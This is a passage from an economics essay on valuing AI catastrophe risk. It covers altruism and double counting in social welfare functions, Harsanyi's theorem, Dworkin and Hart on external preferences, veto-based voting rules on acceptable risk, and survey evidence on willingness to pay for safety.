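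Counting a child both ways also has awkward consequences, which Bernheim (1989) identified in *Intergenerational Altruism, Dynastic Equilibria and Social Welfare*. Suppose a family has $150,000 and everyone's utility has a curvature of 1. The parent would keep $100,000 and leave the child $50,000, but the planner, who gives the two equal weight, would prefer that each have $75,000. If the government enforces that split, the parent thinks the child already has too much and leaves nothing. Bernheim finds that the best policies for such a planner generally leave no room for voluntary gifts between generations.

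The planner's preferences may also change. If we add a grandchild and keep the weights of 0.5, the parent, child and grandchild have total weights of 1, 1 and 0.75. The grandchild's weight comes equally from the parent's concern, the child's concern and the planner's. Once the parent dies and is no longer counted, the child and grandchild each have a weight of 1. A planner who had decided to favor the child over the grandchild would now want to treat them equally, unless the planner kept counting the dead parent's wishes.

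This is a serious flaw when the choice about AI is one that nobody can undo. A planner could accept an extinction risk today based on a calculation that the same planner would reject a generation later, even without new information about AI.

The problem shrinks if the planner counts enough generations. Suppose the total covers every generation, including past ones, and the planner's direct weight falls by a fifth from each generation to the next. People still give each later generation half the weight of the one before. The concern of parents, grandparents and earlier ancestors then multiplies every generation's direct weight by 1 + 0.625 + 0.625² and so on, or about 2.7. Since this multiplier is the same for every generation, counting altruism doesn't change the result.

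Eden reaches a similar result in a model with a growing population. If the planner gives future generations enough weight, altruism between generations barely affects which policies rank highest, because each generation's concern for its children roughly cancels against its parents' concern for it, as in the Alice and Bob example. The simplest course for an analyst who already gives future people substantial direct weight is to leave out the concern between parents and children.

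### Humanity itself

A 90-year-old woman who would give up savings so that people still exist in 2300 may not be thinking of anyone in particular. She might want the species to survive, or its music, languages and science. No individual receives that benefit, so including her concern in the total can't double-count a benefit already recorded for someone else. The closest concept in environmental economics is existence value, such as the value people place on the survival of whooping cranes they will never see.

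Her concern may still overlap with a separate entry for future people's welfare. Suppose she would pay $10,000 for humanity to flourish in 2300, but only $7,000 if the people of 2300 were just as numerous and happy but knew nothing of any language, music or history that exists today. The $7,000 is for the people and the other $3,000 is for the culture. The analyst should add only the $3,000 if the total includes that separate entry, and the whole $10,000 if it doesn't.

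If the cranes die out, people will be alive to regret it, but if an AI kills everyone overnight, nobody will be left to feel the loss. This difference matters because Posner and Sunstein count moral commitments only when violating them would make people worse off. On a strict reading, they would count only the woman's dread beforehand. Shulman and Thornley point out, however, that on some theories of welfare, a person is worse off whenever a preference goes unsatisfied, whether or not they know about it.

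The second approach fits ordinary practice better. A father who buys life insurance will not be alive to feel relieved when it pays out, but economists would still say the policy was worth something to him. How much people will pay depends on what they want to happen, including after they die.

An analyst should also multiply her $10,000 by the probability of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, not by the whole catastrophe risk. The whole risk includes disasters that kill most people but leave enough survivors to rebuild, and those would not defeat her hopes for 2300. Shulman and Thornley cite estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord that put the risk of full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5 percent, but the risk that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential at 0.1 percent. If AI catastrophes were similar, using the whole risk would overstate concern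 for humanity by a factor of fifty. Most AI scenarios probably leave less hope of recovery than nuclear war does, so the error would be smaller.

AI might also protect humanity from other dangers. Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 3 percent over the century. If AI-designed vaccines cut that by a third, someone who cares only about humanity's survival should subtract one percentage point from the risk that AI adds.

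Measuring this kind of concern is hard, as decades of argument about existence value have shown. Posner and Sunstein recount a 1992 exchange in which Rosenthal and Nelson called existence value incoherent and very difficult to measure, while Kopp defended counting it. Posner and Sunstein agree with Kopp that it should be counted but are much less confident about measuring it.

Donations probably understate the concern because of free riding. Dana borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which people would recycle their bottles if everyone else did too. Without an agreement they don't bother, because one person's bottles make no difference to pollution. In the same way, one $5 gift won't build a refuge, so people may keep their $5 even if they would vote for a $5 tax on everyone. Shulman and Thornley use this point to explain why governments, and not just charities, should pay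 for things like refuges.

Surveys probably overstate this concern, partly because of what economists call warm glow, the satisfaction people get from being generous or saying they would be. Someone who offers $5 to save humanity may be paying for that feeling, and might have got it equally well from offering $5 to save whales. The $5 would then be poor evidence of how much worse off they would be if humanity ended, and would not belong in the total as a cost of extinction.

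Posner and Sunstein imagine a survey finding that the average American would pay $5 a year to protect fish in the Atlantic. Similar surveys could easily find $5 for each of a thousand other causes, for a total of $5,000 a year per person, which few people would really pay. If people saw the whole list, they might offer almost nothing for any one cause. Shulman and Thornley's $1.65 billion depends on whether people would still give $5 for refuges after seeing what else the money could do.

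Dana suggests comparing people's answers instead of taking them literally. If people exaggerate equally what they would pay to protect polar bears and salmon, the ratio between the two amounts is still informative. An analyst could compare what people say they would pay to protect humanity's future with what they say they would pay to reduce their own risk of death, and apply that ratio to the $10 million value of a statistical life. But people get more warm glow from saving humanity than from saving themselves, so this ratio is likely to be too high.

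## Choosing weights in a social welfare function

In a social welfare function, how much each person's concern for humanity's future should count depends on the weights the planner chooses. Even a reliable measure of what people would pay to protect that future would not determine those weights.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The standard argument for adding utilities comes from Harsanyi's *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955). Harsanyi later restated it with three axioms in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*. The first is that each person chooses rationally between gambles, by maximizing expected utility. The second is that the planner does the same when judging what is best for society. The third is the Pareto principle, which requires the planner to prefer option A to option B if at least one person prefers A and nobody prefers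 B.

Together, these axioms imply that the planner ranks options by a weighted sum of individual utilities,

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + ... + aₙUₙ,

in which every weight is positive.

To see why, suppose each person's expected utility is the same under two gambles. Nobody prefers either one, so the planner has no reason to, and the planner's score can depend only on the list of individual expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two different gambles, each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities under the two. Because the planner also maximizes expected utility, the planner's score for the coin toss must be the average of the scores for the two gambles. Only a weighted sum, possibly with a constant added, has this property for every pair of gambles.

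A fourth axiom, that the planner treats everyone symmetrically, makes the weights equal. But equal weights mean little until people's utilities share a unit. Someone's choices between gambles don't determine that unit, because they would be the same if we multiplied all the person's utilities by ten. Harsanyi sets the unit by imagining being in another person's position, with that person's tastes and upbringing, and assuming that people's basic reactions are otherwise much alike. He accepts that nobody can test this assumption directly.

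The axioms also don't specify what people's preferences are about. A woman's utility could depend only on how her own life goes, or also on how her husband's goes. The theorem holds either way, but the two definitions of utility can lead to opposite verdicts.

### How concern changes the weights

Suppose the planner adds everyone's overall welfare, U, with equal weights. Person j's private welfare then enters the total once through j's own utility, and again through the utility of each person who cares about j. If person i puts a weight of a_ij on j's private welfare, then

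j's total weight = 1 + (the sum of a_ij over everyone else).

Adding altruistic utilities equally therefore gives more weight to the private welfare of people who receive more concern. If everyone receives the same amount of concern, as Alice and Bob do, the weights stay equal and the verdict doesn't change.

For an unequal case, suppose Elena and Frank are married and each puts a weight of 0.5 on the other. Grace lives alone and is a stranger to the couple, so she puts no weight on them and they put none on her. An AI project would lower Elena's and Frank's private welfare by 1 point each, because it would add a catastrophe risk and threaten their jobs. It would raise Grace's by 2.5 points, even after allowing for the risk, because it would cure her illness.

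The private changes add up to −1 − 1 + 2.5 = +0.5, so the project passes. But Elena and Frank each lose another half point out of sympathy for the other, so the altruistic total is −1.5 − 1.5 + 2.5 = −0.5 and the project fails. The result changes because the altruistic total counts Elena's and Frank's interests at 1.5 each and Grace's at 1.

The planner can restore equality by weighting Elena's and Frank's overall utilities by 2/3 each and Grace's by 1. Elena's private welfare then counts for 2/3 through her own utility and 1/3 through Frank's, for a total weight of 1. The weighted sum is −1 − 1 + 2.5, which is again +0.5.

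In other cases, equalizing the weights leads a planner to reject a project that everyone affected prefers. Suppose three adults each put a weight of 0.5 on the welfare of a sick child, who is too young to care about theirs in return. An AI project would lower each adult's private welfare by 0.4 points and raise the child's by 1 point. Each adult gains 0.1 overall (−0.4 + 0.5) and the child gains 1, so all four prefer the project. But the private changes add up to −0.2, so a planner who excludes altruism would reject it.

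The adults' concern already gives the child a weight of 1.5. To bring that down to 1, the planner has to give the child's own utility a weight of −0.5, which treats her getting what she wants as bad. Harsanyi's theorem rules out negative weights. For Elena, Frank and Grace, the equalizing weights were all positive, so leaving out altruism could never have overruled a unanimous preference.

A planner who respects unanimity must count this child's interests for more than 1.5 times an adult's. This seems unfair to a child whom nobody loves, but the planner can correct it by giving that child's own utility more weight. For example, if the loved child's own utility has a weight of 0.5, her total weight is 2, so the planner can give the unloved child's own utility a weight of 2. The two children then count equally, each for twice as much as an adult.

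Bergstrom's work on gifts suggests another response. The project is like a joint gift in which the adults give up 1.2 points so that the child can gain 1. If they could transfer welfare to her point for point, each could give up a third of a point and she would gain just as much. The project would then be wasteful, as the private total implies. But the adults can't transfer a cure that doesn't exist yet, so the project may be the only way to give the child what they want her to have.

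Unanimity is less persuasive when it rests on a disagreement about the facts. Suppose AI will replace either nurses or programmers. Each person in the group it replaces loses 20 points, and each person in the other group gains 10. Hana, a programmer, is 90 percent sure it will replace nurses. Ivan, a nurse, is 90 percent sure it will replace programmers. Each expects to gain 7 points (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20), so both are in favor, but together they will lose 10 points whichever group AI replaces.

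Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that Harsanyi's theorems do not extend from risk, where the probabilities are given, to uncertainty, where people may hold different beliefs. Under uncertainty, a planner can't always respect unanimous preferences between gambles and also judge those gambles consistently by their outcomes. This is a serious limitation for AI because people's estimates of the catastrophe risk differ enormously. The three adults' agreement is more robust than Hana and Ivan's because it comes from love for the child, not from incompatible forecasts.

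### Which preferences to leave out

Harsanyi holds that each person has two sets of preferences. Personal preferences guide everyday behavior and favor oneself, one's family and one's friends over strangers. Moral preferences, which a person has when taking an impartial view, give everyone's interests the same weight. Only personal preferences enter the sum, so the planner does not derive a moral verdict from people's own moral verdicts.

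But this distinction doesn't remove family affection from personal preferences. Harsanyi notes that most people's personal preferences "will not be completely selfish." An equally weighted sum of personal utilities would still count Frank for 1.5 and Grace for 1, which is hard to describe as impartial.

Harsanyi excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argues that utilitarian duties come from goodwill toward others, and goodwill toward one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else. Without this exclusion, a person's weight could become negative. If each of 2,000 people values every point an unpopular neighbor loses at a thousandth of a point, the neighbor's weight falls from 1 to −1, and harming him raises the total. Chang (2000) points out in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* that, however mild the hatred, persecution could look like an improvement if enough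 people shared it.

The same arithmetic applies to affection. If 2,000 fans each put a weight of a thousandth on a singer's welfare, the singer counts for three people. Dworkin would exclude both the hatred and the affection as what he calls external preferences, which are about what other people get. He called counting the swimmers' admirers a form of double counting. He would count only personal preferences, which are about a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities.

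Caring more about some people than others can skew the total even when nobody wishes anyone harm. Chang describes a white man who is glad when black people succeed but gladder when white people do, because he identifies more readily with white people. If a planner adds up millions of such preferences, jobs and university places will shift toward white people. Adding up altruistic preferences about AI risk would likewise favor people with large families and people the public finds easy to sympathize with.

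The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to Dworkin in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979), reprinted in Nino's collection *Rights* (1992). Hart argues that real double counting would mean counting a Brahmin's preference twice and an Untouchable's once. In the swimming-pool example, each preference counts only once, and ignoring the admirers would be "undercounting." Hart also considers England's 1967 reform of its law on homosexuality, where the disinterested support of liberal heterosexuals may have tipped the balance, and it is hard to see whom that support treated unfairly.

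Dworkin later wrote that he had meant the phrase "double counting" to summarize his argument, not to make it. Chang agrees with Hart that, in using the phrase, Dworkin assumed what he needed to prove, but still excludes external preferences, arguing that unequal sympathies conflict with a utilitarian's equal concern for everyone.

The altruistic total for Elena, Frank and Grace counts each person's preferences once, as Hart requires, but it counts Frank's private loss one and a half times, which is what Dworkin objects to. A planner who wants to give people equal influence over the decision should follow Hart, and one who wants to give their interests equal weight should follow Dworkin.

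One way to quantify Hart's idea is to give each person a single unit of concern to distribute. Elena would put 2/3 of hers on herself and 1/3 on Frank. If Frank does the same for her, this produces the equalizing weights from before, and the project passes. The sick child's project also passes, with a total of +1.2, because the rule never gives anyone's utility a negative weight. However, if Elena loved Frank and he didn't love her, his interests would count for 4/3 and hers for 2/3, so caring about him would halve her weight relative to his.

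In *Laundering preferences* (1986), Goodin defends filtering preferences before adding them. A sum of utilities counts feeding a starving person and indulging that person's sadism as equally good if both produce the same utility. Goodin argues that we can work out which preferences to leave out from our reason for adding them. If a planner adds preferences because everyone matters equally, the planner should leave out any that are incompatible with that principle.

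Filtering out altruistic preferences can also remove too much. Suppose an engineer quits a well-paid job at an AI company because she thinks its work endangers strangers. If the planner ignores every preference that comes from concern for others, her resignation looks like a mistake, and a policy that nudged her back to work would count as a benefit. Chang makes this objection with the example of environmentalists who recycle out of conviction. He proposes respecting people's moral views when they apply them to their own lives, but not when they want to impose them on others.

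This works well for recycling but less well for catastrophe risk, because nobody can accept or refuse that risk for themselves alone. The engineer can decide where she works, but any limit she wants on her own risk would also limit the benefits available to Grace.

To exclude external preferences without overruling unanimity, Chang also proposes putting the Pareto principle first and using fairness only to settle disagreements. The sick child's project would go ahead because everyone wants it. Elena, Frank and Grace disagree about their project, so the planner would add up their private welfare, and it would go ahead too.

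Small changes can flip the verdict under this rule. If one of the three adults lost 0.51 points instead of 0.4, she would narrowly oppose the project. The planner would then go back to the private total, which would then be −0.31, and reject the project. In a country of millions, somebody will almost always disagree, so the planner would nearly always just add up private welfare.

### Adding welfare instead of preferences

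Another approach is to stop adding up preferences. Adler observes in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* that economists usually assume a person is better off in an outcome she prefers. The engineer is a counterexample because she prefers, all things considered, to leave, even though leaving will make her poorer and probably no safer. A planner who treats her preference as a measure of her welfare will count her sacrifice as a benefit to her.

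The philosopher John Broome reads Harsanyi's theorem as a claim about what is good for people, not what they prefer. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* states the Pareto principle in these terms: if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, and better for someone, then it is better overall. The four people in the sick child's household may all prefer the project without all being better off. If the adults' support is purely unselfish, the project makes three people worse off and one better off, so a planner could reject the project without violating this version of the principle.

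The planner then needs to know how much of people's altruism affects their own welfare. In *Utility, Informed Preference, or Happiness* (1999), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng separates a "minding" effect from a "concerning" effect. If a mother lies awake because her son is ill, her distress is a minding effect and part of her own welfare. Any further willingness to give up some of her own happiness for his sake is a concerning effect. Ng would include the first effect in social decisions and exclude the second, to avoid counting the son's welfare more than once.

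The table applies this to the two examples, assuming that people feel half of their concern as joy or distress of their own.

| What the planner adds | Elena, Frank and Grace | Three adults and a child |
|---|---|---|
| Private welfare without concern | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Welfare including felt concern | 0 | +0.55 |
| Preferences including all concern | −0.5 | +1.3 |

Including felt concern doesn't count Frank's loss twice, because Elena's distress is a separate harm. It still gives Frank more weight than Grace, since hurting him also hurts Elena. A planner who finds that unfair can exclude felt concern as well, but would then ignore real unhappiness.

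A planner who counts only the concern people feel would include parents' joy at an AI-designed cure. Against that joy, the planner would count little more than parents' dread of a catastrophe, because a catastrophe that kills everyone leaves nobody to grieve. On this view of welfare, the total is correct even though it looks one-sided.

Harsanyi's method of comparing people's welfare is also difficult to apply here, because it relies on imagining oneself in someone else's position. Adler objects that this ignores the limits of personal identity. For example, a childless sixty-year-old planner may be unable to imagine being a six-year-old girl while remaining himself in any meaningful sense, yet the weight he gives her depends on this kind of comparison.

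AI developers face a version of the same problem when they train models on people's judgments. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that current methods mistakenly treat judgments about a particular norm as all-things-considered preferences. Someone who marks one answer as less harmful than another has applied a single standard, and might still prefer the other answer overall. The paper also warns that the sum of people's preferences may not track either their welfare or what is normatively acceptable.

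Answers about AI risk can differ in the same way. A teacher might accept a 4 percent risk of catastrophe if she considers only her own prospects, and 3 percent if she also considers how her children's fate would affect her happiness. But she might vote against anything above 1 percent because she thinks it wrong to gamble with humanity. The first two figures describe her welfare, while the third is her answer to the question the planner is trying to settle. A planner who adds up answers of the third kind has become what Chang calls "a political pollster" and is no longer measuring welfare.

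Polling people on a moral question may still be a good idea. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favor approaches based on agreement rather than ones that add up preferences, partly because people's values conflict. A planner who wants people's all-things-considered judgments to decide the acceptable risk can put it to a vote instead of treating their answers as amounts of welfare.

### Voting on the acceptable risk

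Someone who cares about others still gets only one vote, but that concern can decide the outcome. The sick child has no vote. All three adults would reject the project if they voted only in their own interests, but they approve it unanimously when they vote as they actually feel. Her interests count only through the adults' concern for her, so asking them to set it aside would leave her out completely.

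A majority can still ignore a minority that has much more to lose. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies voting rules that guard against this. Each voter ranks the options and marks which ones are acceptable. The rule then determines which options society consents to, and one of them is chosen later. The simplest rule accepts any option that a set share of voters, such as half, find acceptable.

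To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues adapt a rule called the proportional veto core, which divides veto power equally among voters. A group can block an option if all its members find the option unacceptable and the share of options they all prefer to it is greater than 1 minus the group's share of the voters. For example, 35 percent of voters, if united, can block roughly the 35 percent of options they like least.

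Suppose 100 voters consider ten AI policies, with catastrophe risks of 1 percent, 2 percent and so on up to 10 percent. Riskier policies bring larger benefits. Thirty-five cautious voters prefer less risk and find anything above 3 percent unacceptable. The other 65 prefer the larger benefits and find the 1 and 2 percent policies unacceptable because those policies give up too much benefit.

| Rule | Risks society consents to |
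|---|---|
| At least half of voters find it acceptable | 3% to 10% |
| Proportional veto | 3% to 7% |
| Veto weighted by approval | 3% to 5% |
| Weighted veto, with priority for policies everyone accepts | 3% |

Under the proportional veto, the cautious voters block the 8, 9 and 10 percent policies. They can't block the 7 percent policy, because they rank only six of the ten policies above it and would need to rank more than 6.5.

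The third rule compares the size of the blocking group with the number of people who approve of the option, instead of with the whole electorate. Here the ratio is 35/65, or about 54 percent, so the cautious voters can block the five riskiest policies. Dong and colleagues prefer this rule because a small group's veto power stays close to its share of the electorate, while a majority can block anything it finds unacceptable. The last rule adds the principle that society should not consent to an option some people reject when another is acceptable to everyone.

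Under all of these rules, a voter's reason for objecting makes no difference. Thirty-five people who fear for their grandchildren have the same veto as 35 who fear for themselves, and loving more people doesn't increase it. The cautious voters' concern therefore can't multiply as it does in a sum of altruistic utilities. But a voter who would lose everything under a policy also has no more power than one who mildly dislikes it, provided they rank the policies the same way and accept the same ones.

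Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five collections of real and simulated preferences, including one from a survey in which 301 people set priorities for kidney transplants. They also tested a rule closer to a social welfare function. This rule accepts an option if its average utility exceeds the average voter's threshold for accepting it. In 27 of 60 kidney cases, it accepted at least one option that a minority could have blocked under the proportional veto. Simple majority approval did so in 37 cases, and the weighted veto in none.

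The proportional veto had the opposite weakness. In all 60 kidney cases, it accepted some option that fewer than half the voters approved of, which the weighted veto never did. These tests did not include catastrophe risk, but they show that averaging utilities can override a minority when preferences are ordinary, not just in invented cases.

Veto rules depend heavily on the list of options. If someone added ten more policies, with risks from 11 to 20 percent, the cautious voters would have to use their veto on those first. Assuming the other 65 voters still prefer more risk and accept everything above 2 percent, the highest risk allowed would rise from 7 to 14 percent under the proportional veto and from 5 to 10 percent under the weighted veto, even though nobody's concern for themselves or others had changed. A developer who wanted permission for a 10 percent risk could get it by getting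 several riskier policies onto the ballot.

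## Asking people questions whose answers can be added

An analyst who adds up amounts of money needs to know which concerns went into each amount, and that depends on how the question was worded. Votes can be counted without knowing this, because each voter counts once whatever their reasons. Asking people to explain their motives afterwards is unreliable. It works better to vary who benefits and who pays, and see how the answers change.

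### Five wordings

Suppose a road-safety program is worth $100 to Nora for her own protection and $60 to her brother Omar for his. The table shows the most Nora would offer under five wordings of the question, and the sum of her answer and Omar's. In the first pair of columns, each sibling is a pure altruist who values the other's gains and losses at 50 cents on the dollar. In the second pair, each values the other's safety at the same rate but doesn't care what the other pays.

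| Question | Pure altruism: Nora | Both | Safety-focused: Nora | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is your own protection worth to you? | $100 | $160 | $100 | $160 |
| What would you pay if everyone paid the same? | $87 | $160 | $130 | $240 |
| What would you pay if others paid exactly what it is worth to them? | $100 | $160 | $130 | $240 |
| What would you pay if it depended on you alone? | $130 | $240 | $130 | $240 |
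| What should each person pay, if you might be either of you? | $80 | $160 | $120 | $240 |

The correct totals for a compensation test are $160 under pure altruism and $240 under safety-focused altruism. The first question therefore gives too low a total if people care only about each other's safety, and the fourth gives too high a total if they are pure altruists. The other three give the right total in both cases, but each has a weakness.

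The equal-payment question is the most realistic, because compulsory taxes fund most public programs. As a pure altruist, Nora offers only $87, because Omar would have to pay $87 for something worth $60 to him. To answer correctly, she has to know what the program is worth to Omar. In a country of millions, she would have to guess what it is worth to everyone else, and a wrong guess would distort her answer.

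Per-Olov Johansson proposed the third wording, which removes the need to guess. With it, a pure altruist offers only her private value, while someone who cares only about Omar's safety still adds $30. According to *The Limits of Self-Interest* (Finkel and Johnson, 2018), the US Environmental Protection Agency has recommended this kind of survey because it isolates safety-focused concern.

However, Johansson's wording gives the wrong total when people's altruism is mixed. Suppose Nora and Omar value each other's safety at 50 cents on the dollar and each other's money at 25 cents. The correct total is $192, but their answers add up to $200. The total is too high because each assumes that the other pays only a private value, while the analyst adds up their offers, which are larger. The error is small for two people but can be very large for a whole country.

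The fourth question is suited only to measuring concern for people who will pay nothing and aren't counted in the total, such as future generations protected by a refuge that today's taxpayers build. When the concern is for anyone else, adding the answers repeats the mistake that led Alice and Bob to the larger apartment.

In the last wording, proposed by Beeson and colleagues, people answer as if they could be anyone in society, which philosophers call deciding behind a veil of ignorance. Each person states the most that society should spend, and the analyst divides this by the number of people to get a "citizen" value. Beeson and colleagues argue that this removes the effect of tax shares and so replaces "one pound, one vote" with "one person, one vote". Unlike a ballot, the method still measures how strongly each person feels.

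Citizen values also include people's views about fairness. Someone who cares most about the worst-off will favor a program that protects them, even if it is worth less in total. So these values suit a total meant to reflect the public's views on distribution, but not one meant to contain only private values. Beeson and colleagues' proof also assumes that everyone has the same concern for people in each position and that a dollar is worth the same to rich and poor. For AI risk, the survey would have to specify whether the possible positions include children and people not yet born, because an adult who might turn out to be a five-year-old has much more life to lose.

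### Why people often offer less for public safety

People who care about others' safety should offer more for a program that protects everyone than for a device that protects only themselves. Greensboro residents surveyed by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest (1988) offered about five times as much to protect their state as to protect themselves, and about six times as much to protect the whole country. According to Bergstrom, the residents first valued a hypothetical product that would reduce their own risk, then an advertising campaign that would reduce other people's risk by the same amount. People don't usually pay for the advertising that warns them, so the residents had little reason to think about costs to others. The survey's questions are closest to the fourth wording, so the answers can't be added safely.

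Several road-safety surveys found the opposite. In *The Value of Private Safety Versus the Value of Public Safety*, Johannesson, Johansson and O'Connor (1996) offered one group a safety device for their own cars and another group road improvements that would reduce risk by the same amount. People would pay more for the device. The researchers found this surprising, even though they showed that some altruists could answer this way without being inconsistent, as Nora does when she offers $87 instead of $100.

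Andersson and Lindberg compared more kinds of beneficiary. In 1998 they mailed a survey to 1,950 people in the Swedish city of Örebro, and 55 percent replied. Each of five groups considered a measure that would eliminate the risk of death or severe injury in the city's traffic. The price was between 200 and 20,000 kronor a year (about $25 to $2,500), or twice that for a whole household. Four groups considered renting a device, and the fifth considered a public program with a compulsory fee for everyone in the municipality.

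| Who the measure protects | Average offer, compared with protecting oneself |
|---|---|
| One's own child | 2 to 3 times |
| The whole household | 1.7 to 1.85 times |
| A relative or friend | 0.33 to 0.51 times |
| Everyone in the city | 0.33 to 0.57 times |

These answers are inconsistent. People would pay at least a third as much for one friend's safety as for their own, yet they offered little more than half as much for a program that would protect themselves, their friends and the rest of the city as for their own safety alone. They also offered no more for a whole household than for one child. The samples differ, because the survey about children went only to mothers, but that can hardly explain the lower offers for the citywide program.

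Part of the explanation may be that people don't want to force others to pay. Gyrd-Hansen, Kjær and Nielsen (2016), in *The value of mortality risk reductions*, tested this with an internet survey of 1,200 Danes in six equal groups. Respondents chose between road-safety measures that would lower everyone's annual risk of death from 4 in 100,000 to between 1 and 3 in 100,000 for ten years. One group considered an ordinary tax. Another read Johansson's condition that everybody else would pay exactly what the measure was worth to them. The first group would pay about 970 kroner a year per household for each 1-in-100,000 reduction, and the second about 1,310, or 35 percent more.

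A third group predicted what most Danes would choose, and their predictions implied a value of only about 470 kroner. Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much others value safety and lower their own offers out of consideration for them. If so, adding up answers to the ordinary tax question undervalues safety. But respondents may instead have exaggerated their own willingness to pay and been more honest about everyone else's, in which case the predictions could be closer to what people would really pay.

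Answers in the survey also depended on how the question was presented. Another group, which included only people with access to a car, considered the same road measures and the same kind of tax, but saw only the reduction in risk and not the number of lives it would save. They offered about 630 kroner on average, instead of 970. Mentioning the lives saved seems to have mattered more than Johansson's condition did. The group that would pay about 780 kroner for private equipment didn't see the number of lives either, so comparing their answer with the 1,310 kroner can't show how much of the difference is altruism.

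Distrust of government can also lower offers for public programs. In a study by Svensson and Johansson (2010), cited by Finkel and Johnson, people who disliked taxes or public provision, or who preferred to protect themselves, offered more for private safety than for public safety. Public and private measures also differ in practice, since better road safety might bring lower speed limits and an airbag would not. Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking about compulsory safety equipment as well as better roads, and found no significant difference.

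Warm glow can push the answers the other way. Renting a device for a friend feels generous, whereas paying a compulsory fee along with everyone else doesn't. Andersson and Lindberg suggest this could help explain why people offered so much for those close to them and so little for the city. They also suggest some people will contribute to a public program only if they expect others to do their share.

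### Whether people respect each other's choices

In the Örebro survey's voucher test, 19 to 24 percent of respondents would pay the stated price for a relative or friend to have the safety device. Only 14 to 18 percent of that group would pay the same for a voucher the recipient could spend freely. A pure altruist should like the voucher at least as much, because the recipient could still spend it on the device.

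Andersson and Lindberg compare this with the experiment by Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist (2007) on gifts to a diabetic smoker. In the part they describe, 41 percent of the subjects were willing to donate nicotine patches. Of these, 81 percent would have given less if the gift had been money, and 19 percent would have given the same amount. So about 8 percent of all the subjects were as willing to give money as patches.

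Both results suggest that people's altruism is mainly paternalistic when they choose a gift for one person. It is less clear that they feel the same way about taxpayers in general. The Danes who offered more once others no longer had to overpay evidently cared about other people's money. Someone could refuse to let a brother swap his safety device for cash and still object to a tax that strangers can't afford. An AI survey should therefore measure concern for the people whose gains and losses are being added up, rather than borrow a figure from studies of gifts to relatives.

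### Answers that barely respond to scale

In the Greensboro survey, protecting the whole country instead of one state barely raised the average offer. *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, published in Psychological Science, suggests why. Its respondents said what they would pay to prevent or remedy threats to public health or the environment. Across 16 issues, the average offers correlated closely with ratings of how important each threat was. If people are mainly expressing how much an issue matters to them, doubling the number of lives at stake needn't change the amount they offer much.

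The same study found that people offered somewhat more when humans had caused the harm than when nature had. A survey about an AI catastrophe might therefore produce larger offers than one about an asteroid, even if both events were equally likely and would kill the same people.

Small individual amounts can also add up to an implausibly large total. If 50 million people each offer £40 to help prevent 100 deaths, the total is £20 million per death. In 1985, Jones-Lee and colleagues reported an average of about £40 when they asked around 1,000 people what they would personally pay toward avoiding 100 deaths a year in England and Wales. That amount might reflect a careful judgment about 100 deaths, or it might be what people think a decent person gives to a good cause.

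In 2012, Finkel and Johnson asked about the national trade-off directly, in an online survey of 744 Americans about hypothetical rules to reduce car crashes or remove a carcinogen from drinking water. Half considered a rule that would save 1,000 lives. Each person chose a cost below which the rule was clearly a bargain and a cost above which it was clearly a waste, and Finkel and Johnson took the geometric mean of the two. The other half considered a rule costing $1 billion and chose how many lives it would have to save.

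The mean value per life was $31.5 million. Leaving out the highest and lowest 5 percent of answers reduced it to $5.5 million, and the median was about $340,000. The median also depended on the order of the question. It was about $830,000 for people who started from the cost and $55,000 for those who started from the lives. An analyst could therefore defend values ranging from $55,000 to $31.5 million per life by choosing which average and which version of the question to use.

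Finkel and Johnson argue that questions about large programs are closer to a regulator's decision than questions about one person's tiny risk. That is a fair point, but the answers mix concern for one's own safety with concern for others. The questions didn't tell respondents whether they would benefit personally, and people with lower incomes gave higher values, the reverse of most studies of private risk. Respondents seem to have been judging how the country should spend its money rather than how much of their own they would give up. Finkel and Johnson acknowledge that their method can't separate the kinds of altruism. The answers would help predict a vote, but adding them to private values would count respondents' own safety twice.

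### What people have said about extinction and AI

Surveys about extinction have mostly asked how bad it would be, not how much people would give up to avoid it. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone who counts only deaths should find the first step, from no deaths to 80 percent, worse than the second, from 80 to 100 percent. Someone who puts great weight on humanity's future should find the second step worse, because only extinction ends that future.

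Schubert and colleagues gave different versions of the question to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. The table shows how many of those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order found the second step worse.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| People become unable to have children instead | 47% | 29% |
| Respondents first consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
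| Survivors' descendants would have an extremely good future | 77% | 67% |

A person could value humanity's future at a billion lives and still answer that the first step is worse, so the top row doesn't show that most people care little about the future. If every life counts equally, the first step kills 80 percent of humanity, and the second kills the remaining 20 percent and eliminates the future. The second step is worse only if the future is worth more than 60 percent of everyone alive, or about five billion lives.

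The version about infertility comes closest to separating present deaths from the lost future. It only partly succeeds, because being unable to have children is also a private loss, and the increase in the American sample was not statistically significant. The other versions changed how people thought about the future without removing their fear for themselves or their families. None of them produced an amount that could be added to a total.

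*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China, which asked how likely human extinction is and how high a priority preventing it should be. The median American estimated a 5 percent chance of extinction this century, but people thought the chance would have to be around 30 percent before preventing extinction became the highest priority. Respondents were comparing extinction with other problems, not accepting the risk in return for something, so the 30 percent isn't a risk tolerance. Somebody who fears dying could also give the same answer as somebody who fears for civilization.

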